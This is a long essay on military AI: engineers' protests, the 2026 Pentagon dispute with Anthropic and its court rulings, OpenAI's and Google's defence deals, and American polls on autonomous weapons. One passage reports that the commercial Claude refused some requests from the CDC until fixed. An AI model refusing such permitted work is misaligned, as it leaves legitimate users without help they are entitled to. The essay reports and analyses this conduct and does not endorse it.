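5. Engineers therefore have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence. Citizens may argue about whether to fight a war, but the country should properly equip the soldiers it sends.

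Karp and Zamiska see refusal to do military work as a sign of missing conviction. The second part of their book, "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind", opens with a chapter called "The Abandonment of Belief". *Our Straussian Techocracy*, in Liberties, summarises their view that software engineers choose the "perceived safety of building another app" because they fear the stigma of helping the military.

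The engineer Karp and Zamiska describe has few convictions and goes along with the crowd, unlike a cynic, who is confident that the Pentagon has bad motives. If engineers opposed military work mainly for fear of stigma, they should have been much more willing to support it in private than in public. But Zhang's respondents could answer without colleagues watching, and 58% of them still strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. The people who resigned from Google over Maven also gave up well-paid jobs for a belief, even if Karp and Zamiska may think it the wrong one.

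Their account fits founders better. Someone who starts a photo-sharing company has chosen that product, often for money. *Where Are the Moonshots?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the complaint about trivial products "resonant". Tanner Greer, in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, accepts the description of Silicon Valley but says the critique "sticks to the shallows".

The first step of the argument also makes the past sound more harmonious than it was. Norbert Wiener refused to share a paper with missile engineers in 1947, and most of the Chicago scientists who voted in 1945 wanted to give Japan at least a demonstration before full use of the bomb. Those scientists had already met the obligation that Karp and Zamiska describe by helping to build the bomb, which they did because they feared Germany. Many then objected to a particular use of it. An engineer today could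 likewise accept a duty to defend the country and still refuse to work on autonomous weapons.

Critics of the wider movement point first to the people such technology kills. González's *Militarising Big Tech* describes the American drone strike, guided by location data, that killed the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in September 2011. Two weeks later, a strike based on the same kind of data killed his 16-year-old son. González adds that drones have inadvertently killed thousands of civilians. People made the decisions in those strikes, and Hoffman had argued that AI would make such attacks more accurate. It might, but software that finds targets faster also lets an army attack more of them, so civilian deaths may not fall even if there are fewer mistakes per strike.

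Other critics point to money. Fang writes that the new patriotism "may be genuine, but it is nonetheless self-serving". Palantir became profitable in 2022 thanks to a surge in military work, so when Karp appeals to conscience, he is also promoting his company's products. His argument may still be right, but his financial interest helps explain why someone might distrust military AI without thinking badly of soldiers. In the 1930s, many Americans suspected arms makers of promoting war but still wanted a larger army and navy.

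Weak accountability is a harder problem for Karp and Zamiska, because it would remain even if every executive were sincere and every war just. They ask engineers to build the tools and leave decisions about war to the country's political institutions. This is reasonable only if someone can check what the government has bought and whether it works. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told the Bulletin that other transaction agreements risk corruption and contracts too poorly written to hold a supplier to account. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

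The AI contracts of July 2025 raised similar doubts. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She saw no sign that the contracted systems had been independently assessed. Less than a week before the awards, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts.

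### The protests over contracts with Israel

The largest employee protests of these years were over work for the Israeli government. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply that government with cloud computing. That October The Guardian published an anonymous letter against the contract, which more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon had signed internally. They feared that Israel would use the technology to watch and harm Palestinians. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence.

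The dispute grew after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza. On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Some of those dismissed said they had only watched. Google had responded to the Maven letter of 2018 with debates and a set of principles, though signing a letter is less disruptive than occupying an executive's office.

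A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the laboratory to stop supplying military organisations. Time magazine reported that August that they wanted managers to investigate and end military use of Google's cloud, and to create a body to prevent it in future. The signers wrote that their concern was not about any particular conflict, so their letter is better evidence of attitudes to military AI in general than the Nimbus protests, whose participants objected to one government's conduct in one war. Signers told Time that by August they had received no meaningful response.

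Protesters at Microsoft got part of what they wanted. The company dismissed two employees in October 2024 after they organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and two more lost their jobs after interrupting its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Protesters camped at the company's headquarters, where police arrested about 20 people, and seven people then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees within days. In September it cut off some of the unit's services because a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, but it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The press investigation probably influenced this decision more than the sit-in did, but protesters had been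 demanding such a review for over a year.

Some of the anger at Google reflected cynicism about the company itself. Vanessa Moran, who left Google after it removed its weapons pledge, told the Bulletin that managers had stopped "even trying to tell better lies to us" about following the AI principles.

### Changed minds, lost power or new people?

The rewritten policies show what executives decided, but not what happened among engineers, who may have changed their minds, lost the power to object, or been replaced by colleagues who wanted the work.

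The surveys by Zhang, Aiken and RAND ended before the invasion of Ukraine, so they can't show whether opinion changed afterwards. Companies may not have needed it to change, because RAND's respondents already considered Russia and China serious threats and were overwhelmingly comfortable with many uses away from the battlefield. A programmer who approved of military logistics software in 2020 had no reason to protest when Meta's models were first used to summarise maintenance manuals in 2024.

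There is better evidence that employees lost bargaining power. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that earlier activism succeeded partly because AI talent was scarce, and that resistance seems to have weakened since. Between late 2022 and early 2023, Google announced 12,000 job cuts, Microsoft 10,000, Meta 21,000 and Amazon 27,000. Roughly one in twenty DeepMind staff signed the 2024 letter, a similar share to that of Alphabet employees who had signed the Maven letter, but only the Maven signatories won a concession. The comparison is rough because DeepMind's researchers are not typical of Alphabet's workforce.

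By 2025 the best AI researchers were scarcer than ever, and that summer Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. This scarcity should have given them more leverage to stop defence contracts than engineers had in 2018. Perhaps few of them wanted to stop the contracts. They also had fewer alternative employers. In 2018 an engineer who left Google over Maven could join OpenAI, which did no military work. By early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all open to defence customers, so threatening to leave for a rival on principle was much less effective.

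New employees must account for some of the change. Anduril and Palantir recruit engineers who already want to work on defence, so their growth brought such people together without changing anyone's mind. Google's workforce changed too. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than half must have joined after the Maven protest even if nobody had left. It is not known whether these newer employees think differently about the Pentagon.

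Ordinary staff's loss of power is probably the best explanation for why their protests achieved less. But opposition may also have become less common, because a petition with few signatures may reflect either fear or indifference. An anonymous survey could help to distinguish the two, especially if it used a method that conceals each person's answer, like the one Golby and Feaver used to study confidence in the military. If the survey found much more opposition than staff expressed openly, fear would be the likelier reason for their silence.

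Researchers would have to question the same engineers again to learn whether they had changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues know whom they invited in 2019, so they could in principle follow up, although many might not reply. Career records could show whether engineers had instead been replaced by others with different views. LinkedIn profiles, which Aiken and colleagues used to find their sample, show when people change jobs. If engineers left Google for employers without military contracts after February 2025, and their successors came disproportionately from defence companies, Google's staff would have become more willing to do military work without anyone being persuaded.

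## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 a company's management, rather than its staff, refused a Pentagon demand. The company, Anthropic, was already supplying its model Claude to the military and had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means fully autonomous weapons.

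In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Meanwhile Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. It included the subheading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

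Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

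Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### The government's argument

The government argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a product. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Hegseth told him that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it.

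According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This also raised a practical worry, because an officer facing a swarm of drones can't wait for such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

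In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued the government's case in milder terms than Hegseth had. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses of it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was true, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But the Pentagon would still have conceded that a supplier may set limits, and someone would have had to decide what counted as "mass" surveillance.

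### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given the consequences of a mistake. In his public statement he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. The objection was therefore practical rather than one of principle, because better technology would remove it.

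His objection to mass surveillance was only partly about reliability. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse.

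The argument was therefore about what "lawful" covers. The contract clause allowed more than Parnell's assurance did, because Pentagon policy lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons and the law permits a good deal of data-gathering. A later defence secretary could withdraw the assurance without breaking the contract.

Amodei denied wanting a veto. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His limits on Claude's use were also weaker than a veto. Lin found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or enforce its terms by technical means.

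The government's fear of a model that refuses orders did have some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and military users had a different version, but a company's training does influence what its model will do.

Neither side's case depended on a low opinion of soldiers. In January Amodei wrote to the Pentagon of his "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. The most cynical statements in the dispute were about Anthropic. Hegseth wrote that, whatever Amodei said, the company's "true objective" was "unmistakable" and was to seize control of military operations. Amodei came close to cynicism himself in a leaked memo to his staff, calling much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new contract "straight up lies". He later apologised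 for the memo, which attacked a rival and an administration rather than the armed forces.

### Claude in the war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Journalists soon reported that American commanders were still using Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to analyse intelligence and help identify and rank targets. In March the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that people made the final decisions. It did not name any company.

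Claude reportedly helped select targets for air strikes while the government was calling Anthropic a threat to national security. This use did not violate either of Anthropic's restrictions, because a person still approved each attack. Many of the Google employees who protested against Maven in 2018 would have objected even to a much smaller military role for AI.

Both sides could cite the war in their favor. The Pentagon had come to depend heavily on a supplier it did not control, which was Hegseth's complaint. But the war also showed that having a human in the loop may mean little when an army attacks quickly. American forces said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. At that pace, it is reasonable to ask how carefully people checked what the software suggested. The average doesn't mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to decide,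 since many officers shared the work and had presumably planned some of the strikes in advance.

One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them children. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped choose the target. According to press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry, the cause was outdated information about the site, which could have misled a human analyst just as easily. The strike is therefore weak evidence about AI's reliability, but it made the previously abstract debate about human oversight much more urgent.

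### What the designation means

Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic explained in its brief to the appeals court, and the two cases that followed had different results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence purchasing provision that Congress considered in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
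| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Similar acts, but the list also includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

A designation under section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a company from supplying certain sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The designation does not bar a company from working for other agencies or stop a defence contractor from using the company's products elsewhere in its business.

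Hegseth's post had therefore claimed far more power than the law gave him. The government's lawyers conceded much of this, telling the San Francisco court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But by then more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

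### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could keep working for civilian agencies but could not win new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

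In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such sweeping penalties.

Much of her evidence came from the government's own conduct. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions. Nobody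 disputed that Anthropic could not alter or disable a model it had already delivered.

The appeals court took that remaining risk seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

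Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", must refer to deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that the law did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so party loyalty doesn't fully explain the split.

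The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed about motive, but they were judging different measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to bar an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. Lin's explanation is more convincing on that point.

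Hegseth celebrated the September ruling with a post that began "Confirmed" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, when the request was still pending and the two sides had not settled, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

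The Pentagon was meanwhile replacing Claude. In early March it had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but they slightly missed the deadline. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the last classified work was about to move to other companies' models.

### Former officials take Anthropic's side

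In early March a group of former defence and intelligence officials and policy experts, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, asked Congress to examine the designation. They argued that using a tool designed for foreign adversaries against an American company set a dangerous precedent.

More former officials and retired officers then backed Anthropic in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from former defence secretary Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology. It lists one brief for the government, from Thayer.

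Briefs, like petitions, don't measure opinion as a poll does, and these people may have objected to the government's methods without sharing Anthropic's concerns about AI. A retired admiral could think that Amodei should have signed the contract and still be alarmed by what happened when he didn't. But these people had spent their careers running the armed forces, so it would be hard to accuse them of despising the military.

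### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth's post. It accepted use of its technology for "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should not have designated Anthropic a risk.

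The published wording was weaker than that list. It barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. It would run the models on its own cloud service rather than inside weapons, keep control of its safety software and assign staff with security clearances to the work. These measures could be more useful than a contractual promise that the supplier cannot check, but outsiders could not judge how well they worked.

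Critics thought OpenAI had undercut Anthropic while its rival was taking a stand. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially bought data. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its models without a further agreement.

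Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than the company had given them. Most of those who resigned over Maven in 2018 would probably not have begun by saying that AI had an important role in national security.

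Some customers also left OpenAI. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. Even if all of them had cancelled, they would have made up less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, whom OpenAI put at 900 million. The campaign began before the Pentagon agreement, partly over an OpenAI executive's donation to a group supporting Trump, so the boycott is weak evidence of what its supporters thought of military AI.

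### The letters from Google and OpenAI staff

In late February more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for limits like Anthropic's. Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging the two companies' leaders to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By early March it had nearly 900 signatures, about 800 of them from Google. Those 800 made up under 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce, compared with almost 6% for the Maven letter, although signers in 2026 could withhold their names from publication.

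A smaller group, including Dean, supported Anthropic in court. According to Lin's order, these 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". The 2018 Maven protest had been a dispute between Google's staff and its managers, whereas this time some senior people took the same side as their juniors, though the company under attack was not their own.

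In late April about 600 Google employees, many from Google DeepMind, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Almost immediately, the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

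### From "the business of war" to particular uses

The Maven letter of 2018 said that Google should not be in the business of war. The joint letter of 2026 asked the companies to refuse only two uses, and its signers were supporting a firm whose model was reportedly being used to help choose targets in Iran. The best-known letters had moved from opposing military work in general to opposing particular uses.

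That change in demands may not reflect a change in opinion. In 2019, soon after the Maven protest, many AI researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues already distinguished between military uses of AI. The joint letter's two demands also came from Anthropic's negotiations, so a pacifist at Google could have signed it as the best option available. By 2026 every large employer in the field worked for the military, which made a demand for complete withdrawal look hopeless.

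Google's April letter is evidence that the broader objection survived, though for a different reason. The letter listed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among its concerns, but it asked Google to reject all classified work because staff would have no way of knowing about such uses or stopping them. An engineer willing to help an army plan evacuations could agree with that. The demand was nearly as sweeping as the one in 2018, but it was based more on secrecy and the lack of any outside check than on a belief that Google should stay out of war.

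## What the public says about military AI in 2025 and 2026

The first pollsters to study military AI asked people about "killer robots". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of about 1,000 Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. In December 2018 the firm Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, and found that 61% opposed using such weapons in war and 22% were in favour. Campaigners valued these figures because treaties on the laws of war refer to the "public conscience", so widespread opposition might carry some legal weight.

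The political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted that this opposition was firm, because pollsters had asked about the weapons without giving any context. In experiments published in 2016, he gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information. Opposition fell when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons, and people became much more willing to use such weapons if they effectively protected American troops.

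### Rivals and treaties

Americans were more willing to develop AI weapons if other countries did so first, according to a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 39% were in favour. If other countries developed the weapons first, 53% would want the United States to do so too, and 32% would still be opposed. Strong support doubled, from about 12% to 25%, in this sample of 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

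A 2018 survey of internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found almost the same shift. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so, compared with Gallup's rise from 39% to 53%. The surveys used different wording and different kinds of sample, so the similar shifts are good evidence that the effect is real.

But mentioning a rival changed fewer minds than the headlines suggest. In Gallup's poll, 39% supported the weapons regardless of a rival and 32% opposed them even with one. The remaining Americans, fewer than a third, either gave an answer that depended on the rival or had no firm view. At most, roughly 32% objected to developing the weapons on principle, because a principled objection should not depend on what other countries do. The true share may be lower, since some of the 32% may have thought the weapons would not work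 or would start an arms race.

In the same poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The question about a hostile country with military AI therefore probably influenced answers by reminding people of a threat they already believed in.

The Reagan Foundation's pollsters got a similar result with an argument about China. In their survey of 2,507 adults in October and November 2025, 27% called more integration of AI into military systems a good idea, 24% called it a bad idea, and 47% said it was too soon to say. Support rose to 38% after respondents heard that military experts thought AI could give a strategic advantage over China (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025, *National Defense Survey*). Most of the new supporters seem to have come from the undecided, because the share who called it a bad idea fell by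 only 4 points.

The pollsters then told respondents that military policy often requires safeguards, such as human oversight of AI systems, especially in lethal situations. In a chart heading in its *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), the Reagan Foundation attributes increased support to both the Chinese threat and the safeguards, but the chart shows that the safeguards added 1 point, well within sampling error. Respondents may not have believed the assurance, or may have already assumed that a person would be in charge.

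The argument about China may have become less persuasive since then. In the foundation's November 2026 survey, 36% of Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country, down from 48% a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

A treaty would restrain rivals too, and it is much more popular than an arms race. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on lethal autonomous weapons and gave them arguments for and against a treaty. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. But after hearing both sides, 74% favoured working towards a treaty that banned the weapons' development, with an international agency to enforce it (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly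 Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

This result is compatible with Gallup's, because someone can want every country to give up autonomous weapons and still want the United States to build them if others refuse. Together, the two surveys suggest that many Americans support the weapons reluctantly, as a precaution.

By 2025 Americans had become slightly more accepting of military AI. The share who told the Reagan Foundation that more military AI was a good idea had risen by 7 points since November 2023, and support for the treaty had fallen by 7 points since March 2024. Both changes are a little too large for sampling error to explain easily, and both happened before the Anthropic dispute and the war with Iran.

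### Human control over lethal force

Most Americans, regardless of party, want a person always to make the final decision to kill. In a Morning Consult poll for ITIF, a technology think tank, 79% held this view, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults online on 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. In the same poll, 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Better technology could remove that objection for at least some of them.

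Answers about medicine suggest that some people might still want human control over weapons even if AI proved more accurate than a person. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted to rely on both the tool and a person, 14% wanted a person alone, and 3% wanted the tool alone. Distrust of the military is unlikely to explain these answers, so part of the demand for human control over weapons probably comes from a general wish to have a person check the machine.

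Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, commissioned another Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults in early March. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), about three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", while 72% supported and 13% opposed requiring a human operator's approval before an AI system could use lethal force.

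One result in that poll looks unreliable. When asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life, 29% of respondents agreed, more than twice the share who opposed requiring human approval. The question called for a yes or a no, but the options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also came straight after a statement in favour of human judgement, so some people who agreed with that statement may have simply agreed again. Others may have wanted human approval to be the rule, with exceptions.

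### How wording changes the result

Two polls covered the use of AI to choose military targets. Lange and Alper of Reuters describe an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll on whether the government should ever use AI to determine the target of a military strike. In March 2026, three weeks into the war with Iran, Quinnipiac asked whether people supported "the military using AI to select military targets". The table lists these results with the others, and "For" always means in favour of the military use.

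| Source and date | What respondents considered | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, autumn 2025 | More AI in military systems | 27% | 24% | 47% |
| The same survey | The same, after hearing of an advantage over China | 38% | 20% | 39% |
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| The same survey | The same, if other countries do so first | 53% | 32% | 15% |
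| ITIF, February 2026 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Lange and Alper, August 2025 | Using AI to determine the target of a strike | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Using AI to select military targets | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| ARI, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to kill | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Among people who took a side, 53% favoured more AI in military systems in the Reagan Foundation's poll, and 45% favoured developing autonomous weapons in Gallup's. Opposition among all respondents was twice as high in Gallup's poll, but the Reagan question also offered "too soon to say", which nearly half of respondents chose. The 8-point gap is therefore a fairer estimate of the difference between asking about "systems" and asking about "weapons", although the polls differed in other ways too.

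The middle option in ITIF's poll had an even larger effect. While 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 62% were counted against doing so. That 62% included 49% who chose "research but not deploy" and 13% who opposed any research. In the same poll, 71% agreed with a question that described research and development as a way to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even without deploying it. Some of the people who told Gallup they supported "developing" autonomous weapons may therefore have wanted research without deployment.

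Opposition was almost the same on the two questions about targets, at 48% and 51%, but support differed by 12 points. The main reason may be that people answering online can usually click "not sure", whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer it to a telephone interviewer. Among people who took a side, opposition was 67% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 59% in Quinnipiac's. This smaller difference could come from the word "never" in the Reuters/Ipsos question or from a real change in opinion.

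Neither question about targets specified whether a person would approve each strike. Quinnipiac's respondents might have imagined an officer checking a list of suggestions or a computer launching missiles by itself. A pollster could measure how much this matters by describing the same system to everyone and mentioning human approval to a random half. Without such a test, nobody knows how many of the 51% would accept the system American forces said they were using in Iran, in which people made the final decisions.

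### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The public tended to take Anthropic's side, but 56% of people in ITIF's poll had heard not much or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Overall, 47% of Americans thought penalising the company was government overreach, while 29% thought it was necessary for national security. Among those aware of the dispute, the split was 50% to 35%. Republicans who were aware of the dispute leaned slightly the other way, with 44% calling the penalty necessary and 39% calling it overreach.

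Support for companies limiting the use of their products was higher when the question did not mention a trade-off. Two-thirds of ITIF's respondents agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants otherwise. When Morning Consult asked people to choose, 53% said companies have a right to restrict military use and 29% said they have a duty to give the military full access for national security.

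The Economist/YouGov poll of 6 to 9 March found a similar lead for the companies (44% to 25%), but nearly a third of respondents chose neither side. Only 24% of Republicans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use, compared with 43% in ITIF's poll two weeks earlier. Trump's order against Anthropic came between the two polls, and Republican voters may have followed him. The war with Iran had also begun by the second poll.

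Wording could explain much of the Republican difference too. ITIF's question named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses that a company might ban, and many Republicans dislike those uses. YouGov's question was about restricting the military's use of AI tools in general. Without a poll that asked the same question before and after Trump's order, it is impossible to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of events.

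ARI's pollsters asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The most popular answer, at 41%, was to negotiate limits or safeguards. A further 16% would ban the company from doing business in the United States, 12% would require it to allow those uses, and 31% were not sure. The list did not include buying from another company, which some people who chose negotiation might have preferred.

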